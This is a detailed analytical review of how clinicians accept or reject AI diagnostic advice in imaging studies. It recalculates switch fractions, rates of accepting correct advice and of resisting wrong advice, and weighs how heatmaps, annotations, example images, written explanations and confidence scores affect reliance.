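Many imaging studies report accuracy with and without AI, but few publish the counts needed to calculate the switch fraction, RAIR and RSR. Two studies give the number of trials that ended in each of the eight possible outcomes: Küper and colleagues' study of 223 dermatologists, and *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), which examines Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer.

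In the second study, 22 endoscopists, four of them experts, looked for cancer or its early stages in 96 videos. They watched each video once with an AI that highlighted suspicious areas and once without it, in either order. The published counts cover about half of the pairs of answers, presumably those in which the unaided viewing came first.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Dermatologists | Endoscopists |
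|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 | 79 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | 154 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | 86 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | 50 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | 11 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 | 629 |
| All trials | | | 5,352 | 1,034 |

The endoscopists switched to the AI's answer in 106 of 310 disagreements (34%). They switched in 86 of the 240 cases where the AI was right (a RAIR of 36%) and kept their own correct answer in 50 of the 70 where it was wrong (an RSR of 71%). Their accuracy rose from 68.7% to 74.5%, but remained below the AI's own accuracy of 85.1%.

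Roser and colleagues report that the endoscopists disregarded correct advice in 16% of all trials. The endoscopists disregarded it in 64% of the trials in which it could have corrected a mistake. The abstract also states that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, but the counts give 31 of 710, or 4%. The 9% is the share of all changed answers in which an endoscopist abandoned a correct answer that matched the AI's advice.

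The researchers suggest that always following the AI would have produced about 16% more correct assessments. That figure leaves out the 55 trials in which the endoscopist's final answer was right and the AI was wrong. With those trials included, the net gain would have been 110 correct answers, or about 11 percentage points.

Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the AI. The endoscopists watched the same videos twice without a break of days or weeks, and in 16 of their 122 changes they switched from an answer that matched the AI's.

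### Why the dermatologists seemed to prefer wrong advice

The dermatologists changed their answers in 221 of 1,953 disagreements with the AI (11%), and their accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 64.9%. They also appeared to accept wrong advice more readily than correct advice (14% versus 10%).

The scoring may explain much of this. Küper and colleagues had participants answer on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). Answers of 61 or above counted as correct for malignant lesions, and answers of 40 or below counted as correct for benign ones. Answers from 41 to 60 counted as wrong for every lesion.

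Suppose a dermatologist starts at 20 and the AI suggests 80. If the lesion is malignant, she has to move 41 points before the researchers count her as accepting the correction. If it is benign, a move of 21 points counts as giving up a right answer. Someone who responds equally to correct and wrong advice can therefore appear to prefer wrong advice. When Küper and colleagues measured how far participants moved the slider, they found that participants gave slightly more weight to correct advice than to wrong advice, a statistically significant difference.

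### Four experiments and an influence index

Campagner and colleagues reanalysed four two-stage experiments, three with medical images and one with electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity). They report totals of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but the experiments they describe add up to 314 clinicians and about 13,900 decisions.

- **Endoscopy:** 274 specialists and trainees judged up to 90 short video clips for bleeding or inflammation in the bowel. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time.
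- **X-ray:** Seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on 12 X-rays, with a real AI system that was right 78% of the time.
- **MRI:** Twelve radiologists looked for knee injuries on 120 scans. They were right 79% of the time unaided, and the simulated AI was right 80% of the time.
- **ECG:** Twenty-one clinicians interpreted 20 traces. They were right 56% of the time unaided, and the simulated AI was right 70% of the time.

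The researchers wanted a measure of how much the AI had moved people, because agreement says little about this:

**Influence index** = agreement between final answers and the AI − agreement between first answers and the AI, both corrected for chance

The correction scores the agreement expected from guessing as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. In the worked example with 100 images, reader A agreed with the AI on 70 images at first and 84 in the end. If benign and malignant answers are equally common, guessing produces 50% agreement, so the corrected scores are 0.40 and 0.68 and the influence index is 0.28. The index doesn't depend on whether the AI's advice was right, so a high value doesn't mean the advice helped.

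Two further measures compare how often readers responded to advice badly and well:

**Automation bias ratio** = odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice ÷ odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice

**Self-anchoring bias ratio** = odds of keeping a wrong answer against correct advice ÷ odds of accepting a correction

Campagner and colleagues calculate each of these odds from all trials. Reader A gave up four right answers and kept six, so the automation bias ratio is (4/96) ÷ (6/94), or 0.65. The total number of trials almost cancels out, so dividing 4 by 6 gives nearly the same result. The ratios therefore contain much the same information as RSR and RAIR.

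| | Endoscopy | X-ray | MRI | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 81% | 72% | 71% | 79% |
| Switches to the AI's answer, out of all trials | 7% | 19% | 3% | 10% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.00 | 0.18 |
| Automation bias ratio | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Self-anchoring bias ratio | 1.90 | 0.20 | 6.94 | 0.96 |

Agreement with the AI was highest in endoscopy, at 81%, but only 7 percentage points of that came from people switching to the AI's answer. The X-ray and MRI experiments had almost the same agreement, even though the orthopaedists switched about six times as often as the radiologists.

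The influence index for MRI is zero overall but between 0.03 and 0.18 in every reported subgroup, so either the overall figure or the subgroup figures are probably wrong. In either case, the radiologists seldom followed the AI.

The researchers take an automation bias ratio above 1 as evidence of bias. This threshold is generous, because a reader with a ratio of 1 gives up half of their right answers when the advice is wrong. Reader A, who gave up 40%, would show no automation bias by this standard.

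They also report "appropriate influence", which compares their measure of appropriate reliance with what chance would produce. It was negative in all three imaging experiments and slightly positive for ECGs. But their model of chance assumes that a reader's confidence always changes after advice and is equally likely to rise or fall. Many readers probably leave their rating unchanged, which alone could make the measure negative, so the negative values are weak evidence that readers handled advice worse than chance.

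### The imaging results side by side

Campagner and colleagues do not give counts for the eight outcomes, but we can estimate the standard measures from what they report. In the endoscopy experiment, readers switched from a wrong answer to correct advice in about 5 of every 100 trials, and from a right answer to wrong advice in 2. We infer from the two bias ratios that readers kept a wrong answer against correct advice in about 9 trials, and a right answer against wrong advice in another 9. RAIR is therefore about 5/14, RSR about 9/11 and the switch fraction about 7/25.

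| | AI accuracy | Initial disagreement | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues, skin lesions | 79% | 36% | 11% | 10% | 86% | +1.0 |
| Roser and colleagues, Barrett's oesophagus | 85% | 30% | 34% | 36% | 71% | +5.8 |
| Campagner and colleagues, endoscopy | 80% | about 25% | about 28% | about 36% | about 82% | about +3 |
| Campagner and colleagues, X-ray | 78% | about 38% | about 50% | about 81% | about 82% | about +9 |
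| Campagner and colleagues, MRI | 80% | about 31% | about 10% | about 14% | about 98% | about +1 |

For the ECG experiment, the same method gives a switch fraction of about 44%, a RAIR of 51% and an RSR of 76%.

The switch fraction varied about fivefold across the imaging studies, although the AI systems were about equally accurate. The MRI radiologists were as accurate as their AI, so they had no general reason to defer to it. The dermatologists were 15 points less accurate than their AI but switched as rarely as the radiologists, perhaps partly because of the slider.

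The X-ray results look by far the best, but they come from only 84 trials. By these estimates, the RSR is based on about 16 trials in which the AI could have misled the clinician. The endoscopists in Reverberi and colleagues' colonoscopy experiment had an even higher switch fraction, 69%, but they gave their two answers in separate sessions.

### Deliberately faulty advice on skin lesions

The largest study of skin lesions tested what happens when a usually accurate AI gives wrong advice, though it doesn't report enough data to calculate RAIR or RSR. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues recruited 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. Participants chose one of seven diagnoses for each image, saw one of several kinds of support, and answered again.

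Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when clinicians saw the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses. A single probability that the lesion was malignant did not improve accuracy, and neither did a set of similar images with known diagnoses.

The abstract's claim that good AI support makes diagnosis more accurate than either physicians or AI alone is doubtful when applied to individual readers. Each batch of 28 images contained four examples of every diagnosis, so the comparable figure for the AI is its average accuracy across the seven diagnoses. This was 77.7%, about the same as the accuracy of readers who had its help. When the researchers combined the AI's probabilities with the answers of several readers, accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 76.9% for the AI alone on the same images.

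To test the effect of faulty advice, the researchers showed 155 participants some images with the AI's real probabilities and others with altered ones. If the AI had favoured the correct diagnosis, they rearranged its probabilities to favour a random incorrect one. The median change in accuracy was +9.5 percentage points with the real probabilities and −6.3 points with the faulty ones. Participants at every level of experience did worse with the faulty advice than alone.

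Tschandl and colleagues conclude that anyone who trusts an AI enough to benefit from it is also vulnerable when it fails. However, the size of the loss may be different for real errors. Real systems tend to confuse lesions that look alike, and those mistakes are harder to spot than a random wrong diagnosis, which is often implausible.

In a smaller test, 11 doctors reconsidered lesions they had examined in person months earlier, without knowing that the patients had been theirs. With the AI's probabilities, their diagnostic accuracy rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. They also switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions. The first answers were real clinical decisions, which is rare in this literature. But the doctors reconsidered the cases from photographs, and no comparison group took a second look without the AI.

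### Pathologists under time pressure

Clinicians often work faster than participants in an experiment. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported the experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. In both sessions, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

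| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 estimates (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common. The researchers conclude that it made them more severe, but the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance, because each group had 19 estimates and the errors varied widely.

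Somewhat better evidence suggests that people rely more on AI when they are hurried. In the later analysis by Rosbach and colleagues, the average reliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. In their regression, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Part of this shift may only reflect that the experts' first estimates were less consistent when they were hurried.

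This experiment also shows that the result can depend on the scoring. The AI reduced the experts' average error. But when the researchers scored only whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the AI led experts to change 38 right answers to wrong ones and only 29 wrong answers to right ones. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the more accurate estimates led to better decisions about which samples were suitable for DNA testing.

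### Do novices gain most, and are they misled most?

Evidence that AI advice helps inexperienced clinicians most is mixed, although it is commonly claimed to both help and mislead them most. In the Barrett's study, non-experts' accuracy rose by 7.0 percentage points, from 67.7% to 74.7%, while experts' rose by 2.5, from 71.3% to 73.8%. Non-experts accepted 38% of corrections and experts 28%, but with only four experts, that difference may be due to chance.

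Tschandl and colleagues found that less experienced readers gained more from AI advice, but the correlation was weak (−0.18), so experience explained only about 3% of the variation in gains. Experts benefited when they were unsure of their first diagnosis but not when they were confident. The researchers counted an answer as confident if it was faster than that person's average.

Two of the largest studies found that novices gained no more from AI advice than experienced clinicians did. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists with up to five years of experience gained 0.7 percentage points, and those with more experience gained 1.1. In Campagner and colleagues' endoscopy experiment, the AI raised the odds of a right answer by about 20% for both specialists and trainees. The residents in the X-ray experiment gained more than their seniors, but that experiment had only seven participants.

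Less experienced clinicians seem to change their answers more. In Tschandl and colleagues' study, the least experienced readers changed 26% of their diagnoses and experts changed 15%. Among the pathologists, the reliance score fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience. Some of the extra changes are corrections, so changing answers more often doesn't necessarily mean being misled more often.

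The ECG experiment gives the clearest sign that novices are easier to mislead than experts, though even there the uncertainty is large. When the clinicians saw only the AI's diagnosis, novices accepted about 64% of corrections and gave up about 39% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Experts accepted about 23% of corrections and gave up about 13% of their right answers.

The imaging experiments that recorded a first answer show much smaller differences between more and less experienced clinicians. Trainees in the endoscopy experiment gave up about 23% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, compared with 18% for specialists. In the Barrett's study, the figures were 29% for non-experts and 28% for experts. The large effect of experience in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study comes from a concurrent design, so it isn't directly comparable.

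### Is over-reliance the larger problem?

The two studies with full counts give opposite answers depending on the definition.

| | Dermatologists | Endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| **Only trials with an initial disagreement** | | |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice | 82 of 569 (14%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| Corrections rejected | 1,245 of 1,384 (90%) | 154 of 240 (64%) |
| **All trials** | | |
| Wrong final answers after wrong advice | 625 of 1,115 (56%) | 99 of 154 (64%) |
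| Wrong final answers after correct advice | 1,251 of 4,237 (30%) | 165 of 880 (19%) |

Across all trials, over-reliance was more common than under-reliance in both groups. But most of the errors counted as over-reliance were mistakes the reader had already made before seeing the advice. When the reader's first answer differed from the AI's advice, under-reliance was far more common. The same was true in the endoscopy and MRI experiments, but in the X-ray experiment the two rates were about equal.

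*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports results in the same direction. The AI led residents to correct about a third of their mistakes and abandon fewer than 2% of their correct diagnoses. The number of fractures they missed fell from 129 to 100. The study doesn't report how often the AI was right when the residents were wrong.

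These results don't support the claim that clinicians mostly follow AI too readily. One reason for caution is that a two-stage design probably exaggerates under-reliance, since the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study seemed less willing to follow the AI once they had committed to an answer.

The two mistakes also differ in their consequences. A clinician who rejects a correction does no worse than without the AI, but one who gives up a right answer makes a mistake because of it. The balance between helpful and harmful switches therefore matters more for safety than the number of missed corrections. That balance was favourable in these studies largely because the AI was right about 80% of the time. If the dermatologists had responded in the same way to an AI that was right on only half of the lesions, the corrections they rejected would still have far outnumbered the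 right answers they gave up, but their accuracy would have fallen by about two percentage points.

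## Whether explanations and confidence scores improve reliance

Besides a diagnosis, some AI systems colour the part of the image that counted most towards the answer, display similar cases, explain the diagnosis in words, or give a percentage for their confidence. Designers hope these aids will help readers tell correct advice from wrong advice. In the two studies with full counts, dermatologists rejected 90% of corrections and endoscopists rejected 64%, so readers' use of advice could improve a great deal.

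Such an aid should lead readers to switch to correct advice more often than they would with the diagnosis alone (a higher RAIR), without leading them to switch to wrong advice more often (no fall in RSR).

Final accuracy can't replace this test. Reader A from the worked example accepted 10 of 20 corrections and 4 of 10 pieces of wrong advice, and finished with 76% accuracy. Suppose that A accepts 14 corrections and 6 pieces of wrong advice after the designers add a heatmap. Accuracy rises to 78%, but only because the AI is right in two-thirds of the disagreements. If it were right in 10 and wrong in 20, the same change in A's acceptance rates would lower accuracy by two percentage points.

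To apply the test, researchers need both kinds of advice and a comparison with the diagnosis alone. If they compare an annotated diagnosis with no AI, they can't tell whether the annotation or the diagnosis made the difference. Readers' first answers matter less here than when measuring reliance on a single system. If researchers randomly assign readers to two displays, the groups should be about equally accurate unaided, so a difference in how often they end up with the AI's answer still reflects the display.

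Most studies contain little wrong advice, so a finding of "no significant increase" in wrong switching may mean only that the study was too small.

### Heatmaps

In principle, readers can use a heatmap to check the advice. They have more reason to trust the advice when the colour falls on a broken bone than when it falls on an empty corner of the image.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, tested this with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each participant received three arm or hand examinations, chosen at random from 21, and decided whether each image showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap, without a diagnosis, and answered again. At the end of each examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence, then gave a final answer for the whole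 examination. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

| Participants' accuracy | Before any AI output | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis and confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heatmap did not improve accuracy when the AI was right, and accuracy fell slightly when the AI was wrong. On examinations with a real abnormality, accuracy fell significantly after the heatmap, from 66% to 58%, then rose to 72% after the AI's diagnosis. One possible reason is that every image came with a heatmap, whether or not the AI classified the image as abnormal. Without the diagnosis, a coloured patch on a wrist could mean that the AI had found a fracture there or had ruled one out.

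The diagnosis and confidence score had a more favourable effect, adding 13 points when the AI was right and taking away 5 when it was wrong. But part of the gain may come from seeing the images a second time. The first answers were about single images, while the final ones were about whole examinations, and some fractures are visible in only one view. The researchers displayed all the images again and asked for another answer just before revealing the diagnosis. That answer would have been a good control, but they left it out of the analysis. They also had no group who saw the diagnosis without the heatmap or the confidence score, so the study can't show what either added.

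Students reported changing their minds more often than qualified radiographers did, in 24% of cases compared with 14% after the heatmap, and in 33% compared with 19% after the diagnosis. From first to final answers, students gained 13.0 points when the AI was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, while qualified radiographers gained 14.7 and lost 4.3. These differences are uncertain, and viewing conditions were poor, since 43% of participants took part on a phone. Trust in the AI fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both groups, even though its output had made them more accurate overall.

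AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study that compared advice with a heatmap to advice alone. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, with at least a month between sessions. They read them first unaided, then with an AI's recommended category, and finally with the category and a heatmap. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, so the errors were more plausible than the random wrong diagnoses that Tschandl and colleagues used for skin lesions. According to the article's headline, AI can make an error "more persuasive", which would fail the second half of the test. Six readers are too few to settle the question, and the heatmap session always came last, so practice could also have changed the results.

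### Annotations on the finding itself

An annotation marks the area that the AI has flagged as abnormal, for example by outlining a suspected bleed. Readers can look at that area and judge it for themselves.

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 participants look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Participants read every scan in three separate sessions, in random order: unaided, with the AI's prediction, and with both the prediction and annotations. The trial later appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Yesil's summary of that version, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026), reports that 50 participants were radiologists and 75 were other physicians or trainees, and that the AI's advice was wrong in 20% of cases.

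Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved diagnostic performance, particularly on difficult scans with a bleed. Correct annotated advice multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with unaided reading, so a reader who was right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 88% of the time with it. The annotations account for only part of this gain, because the advice also included a prediction.

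These results satisfy the first half of the test, but they cover only correct advice, so they don't show whether annotations also made the AI's wrong predictions more convincing. A mark on a harmless calcification might lead a reader to make the same mistake as the AI.

Participants did the unaided reading in a separate session, so they gave no first answer just before seeing the advice. The trial's reliance figures therefore follow the traditional view, and the over-reliance figure includes mistakes readers would have made on their own. The denominator of the under-reliance rate includes many easy scans on which nobody needed the advice, so the rate makes resistance to corrections look rarer than it was.

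Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance, probably partly because the AI made 40 correct predictions and only 10 wrong ones. With that mix, a reader who rejects 10% of the correct advice makes four mistakes, while one who accepts 30% of the wrong advice makes three. The conclusion may not hold for a less accurate AI.

Annotations also seem to help people who don't specialize in imaging. In *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, Morton reports on an earlier chest X-ray study, led by Gaube, in which internal medicine and emergency physicians improved significantly with annotated advice. That result also concerns correct advice.

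*AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which 60 faculty members and 62 students looked for bone loss between the roots of teeth on X-rays. Accuracy was 87.8% in the group without AI, 84.0% in the group that saw the AI's annotations on the image, and 84.4% in the group that read its recommendations as text. These differences were not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the AI made participants less accurate overall.

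More worryingly, students who saw the annotations agreed significantly more often with wrong recommendations on certain difficult teeth. This suggests that the display influenced some of them, but testing many teeth separately will sometimes produce a significant difference by chance. The trial also had no group that saw the diagnosis without annotations, so it can't separate the effect of the annotations from that of the advice.

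Readers' opinions of an aid cannot replace testing its effect on their decisions. In the head CT trial, participants, especially novices, rated annotated advice as more useful than the prediction alone. In Chanda and colleagues' study of melanoma diagnosis, explanations based on the features that dermatologists look for increased the dermatologists' trust and confidence, but they were not significantly more accurate with the explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite research by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how useful people said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

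### Example images

Another way to help readers check a diagnosis is to show them other cases of the same condition. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) displayed the AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray alongside four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as showing that condition. If the AI diagnoses a collapsed lung, for example, the reader can compare the patient's X-ray with four that show collapsed lungs. The two "factors" are the AI's retrieval of suitable images and the reader's recognition that they match.

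The study compared this aid with two others and with no AI. Twenty-five radiologists and 44 physicians from other specialties each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three under each condition, choosing from 14 options. The researchers selected the images so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them. Participants gave one answer per image, with any advice visible from the start.

| Physicians' accuracy | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and optional heatmap | Diagnosis and four examples |
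|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 45% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| AI wrong | 24% | 27% | 25% | 27% |

There is weak evidence that example images work best. When the AI was right, accuracy was five points higher with example images than with the diagnosis alone, but each of the two accuracy figures has a margin of error of about 12 points. The paper describes about 70% as the highest "overall accuracy", but this figure covers only the images that the AI got right. Across all images, accuracy was about 55% with the examples and 52% with the diagnosis alone.

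Solomon and colleagues draw two conflicting conclusions about wrong advice. They suggest that physicians trusted the AI too much, because physicians were much less accurate when it was wrong, and also that physicians relied on their own expertise in those cases. The first conclusion doesn't follow, since physicians without AI were also much less accurate on those images, which were probably harder. The second is uncertain because, with 14 options, a physician who would have chosen one wrong diagnosis unaided may have adopted the AI's different wrong diagnosis, with no change in accuracy. To apply the second half of the test, researchers would have to count how often physicians chose the AI's wrong answer.

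The subgroup results are weaker still. When the AI was right, radiologists were right about 65% of the time with the examples, compared with 60% with the diagnosis only and 50% with the heatmap. Each of these figures is based on roughly 50 answers. About 30% of physicians' low-confidence answers were right with the examples, compared with 15% with the diagnosis only. But physicians rated their confidence after using the aid, so the aid may have changed which answers they felt unsure about.

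### Explanations in words

The format in which a large language model explains a diagnosis seems to affect how well radiologists use its advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of their results, radiologists performed best and relied on the model more appropriately when it set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to physicians.

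A plausible explanation is that readers can compare each step of an argument with the image, whereas a list has no steps to check. For example, if the model bases its diagnosis on fluid around the lung and the reader sees no fluid, the error is obvious.

Written explanations do not always have this benefit. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested them on a task outside medicine, in which 240 people with experience of used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. The AI assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined advice, and some also saw the two separate assessments, a written explanation, or both. Each participant judged 16 cars, and the AI's advice was right for 75% of the cars in the study.

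Participants gave no first answer, but the researchers assigned them to the four displays at random.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advice only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Between the first row and the last, participants followed correct advice about 10 percentage points more often and wrong advice about 8 points more often. Their accuracy rose because the AI gave three times as much correct advice as wrong advice, not because they got better at telling the two apart. Accepting all of the advice would have given them an accuracy of about 75%.

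The separate assessments clearly failed the test, because participants followed both correct and wrong advice significantly more often. The result for explanations is less clear. On average, they raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 70% to 75%, and wrong advice from 60% to 62%. Only the first increase was significant, but the two increases did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that explanations made errors easier to recognise.

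Displaying the two separate assessments made a difference almost only for cars where they agreed. For these cars, it increased how often participants followed correct advice from 71% to 80%, and wrong advice from 63% to 75%. Participants apparently treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its assessments agreed or not. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could share the same mistakes.

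In imaging, a heatmap that highlights a suspicious spot could similarly be mistaken for independent support for a cancer diagnosis, when it describes the same calculation that produced the diagnosis. It shows readers where the AI found its evidence, but not whether that evidence is good. Disagreement between an AI's assessments could be a useful warning if it predicted errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests showing separate assessments only when they disagree, and explaining the conflict.

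### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help readers choose which advice to accept if the AI is right more often when it is more confident. Suppose that in reader A's 30 disagreements with the AI, the AI is highly confident in 14 of the 20 cases it gets right and 2 of the 10 it gets wrong. If A switches only when the AI's confidence is high, final accuracy is 82%, compared with 80% from accepting all the advice. If the AI is instead highly confident in 7 of the 10 cases it gets wrong, the same strategy gives 77%.

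The confidence scores from the radiographers' AI could be misleading. In one examination, the AI missed an abnormality with 99.3% confidence, while its confidence in a correctly identified abnormality was 83.6%. A radiographer guided by these scores would have had more reason to accept the error than the correct finding.

Even an informative confidence score may not improve the final answers. In Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, the score changed when people followed the AI but did not make them significantly more accurate. The format may also matter. In Tschandl and colleagues' study of skin lesions, a probability for each diagnosis helped clinicians, while a single probability of malignancy did not. Even the detailed probabilities misled clinicians when the AI got them wrong.

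A good experiment on confidence scores would show both high and low confidence with both correct and wrong advice. In *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, Prinster and Mahmood (2024) varied both confidence and correctness in a chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians. They also compared local explanations, which concern the individual image, with global ones, which concern how the system works in general. As the title indicates, the type of explanation affected both diagnostic performance and trust.

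### Which aids passed

| Aid | Task | Did readers follow more correct advice? | Did they follow more wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Radiology diagnoses | Probably, since performance was best in this format | Probably not, since reliance was more appropriate |
| Annotations | Head CT | Yes | Unclear |
| Annotations | Dental X-rays | No sign of it in overall accuracy | Yes, among students on some teeth |
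| Example images | Chest X-rays | Possibly | Unclear |
| Heatmap before a diagnosis | Arm and hand X-rays | No | Possibly |
| Diagnosis with a confidence score | Arm and hand X-rays | Yes, compared with no AI | Possibly |
| Separate assessments | Used-car prices | Yes | Yes |
| Written explanations | Used-car prices | Yes | Unclear |

Step-by-step reasoning in radiology has the strongest evidence of helping readers both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Annotations on head CT helped readers accept correct advice, so they are promising for a system that is usually right but whose corrections clinicians too often reject. A system that makes frequent errors also needs an aid that helps readers reject wrong advice, and no heatmap or confidence score in these imaging studies clearly did that.

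## What switching in a study says about trust and clinical use

A reader can switch to the AI's answer without trusting the AI. For example, a radiologist might call a head scan normal, see that the AI has flagged a spot near the skull, look again, find a small bleed and change her answer. Researchers would count this as a switch, but she acted on what she saw in the scan and would have done the same if a student had pointed out the spot. A reader who is guessing may also switch to advice from a system they consider only slightly better than a guess, and one who fears a lawsuit may switch to advice they think is wrong.

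A reader can trust an AI without switching, either because the AI's answer already matches hers or because she is more confident in her own answer on that scan.

### Trust ratings and switching

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for a link between trust and switching. Their 12 participants were UK reporting radiographers, who have extra training in writing diagnoses from X-rays. Each judged 18 examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder, first from the X-rays alone, then with heatmaps, and finally with the AI's diagnosis. They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 5 and said whether its output would change their mind.

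Of the 216 responses, 2 were "yes", 35 "maybe" and 179 "no". The correlation between trust and willingness to change was almost zero (Kendall's tau of −0.007, on a scale from −1 to 1, p = 0.90). The radiographers said whether they would change their diagnosis but did not give a new one after seeing the AI's, so the study recorded no actual switches.

This is weak evidence that trust and switching are unrelated. The analysis covered 216 responses from 12 people, and only two responses were a clear "yes". In 147 responses, the radiographer fully agreed with the AI's diagnosis and had no reason to switch. Trust was higher in these cases, so including them could hide a real link between trust and switching when the radiographer and the AI disagreed. Only 23 responses were complete disagreements.

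The link between trust and agreement was clearer, but the radiographers rated their trust after seeing the AI's answer, so their ratings may partly reflect whether it had just agreed with them. We also cannot tell whether their trust was justified, because the reference standard was the radiographers' own majority view.

Radiologists who use an AI in their daily work also trust it mainly when it agrees with them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists at a practice that reads scans remotely and uses an AI to mark suspected bleeding in the head. Thirty-three said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their interpretation, and only 2 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

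Yet 23 of the radiologists said the AI made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift. It can do that only if they sometimes act on a flag for something they had not seen. At least 21 of the 23 did not say they trusted the AI when it contradicted them, so they apparently think its flags are worth checking but not convincing.

In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong. But they rated their trust at the end, so following the AI may have increased their trust rather than resulted from it. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about trust before the first case and comparing each reader's rating with their switch fraction.

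### From the study to the clinic

A hospital considering an AI system may care less about trust than about whether its radiologists will switch as often as the participants in a study. Working conditions could raise or lower the switch fraction.

| In the clinic | Why readers might switch more | Why readers might switch less |
|---|---|---|
| Disease is rarer | "No disease" advice is more often right | More of the AI's flags are false alarms |
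| Readers know the patient's history | The history may support the AI | The history may tell them something the AI doesn't know |
| Readers have less time | They have less time to check the advice | The advice may arrive after they finish the report |
| Readers use the AI for months | It may earn a good reputation, or their own skills may fade | Repeated false alarms may teach them to ignore it |
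| Patients can sue | Overruling a correct flag looks bad in court | Withdrawing a positive answer feels risky |

The effect of rarer disease is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an AI catches 90% of brain bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. In a study where half of the scans show a bleed, 90% of its flags are correct. In a clinic where 2% of scans show a bleed, 1,000 scans produce 18 correct flags and 98 false alarms, so only 16% of the flags are correct. The share of the AI's "no bleed" results that are correct rises from 90% to 99.8%. A radiologist who accepted flags as readily as in the study would make many more mistakes.

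Radiologists notice the false alarms. In a survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, only 12 of 65 radiologists thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. Many respondents blamed harmless calcifications and image artefacts.

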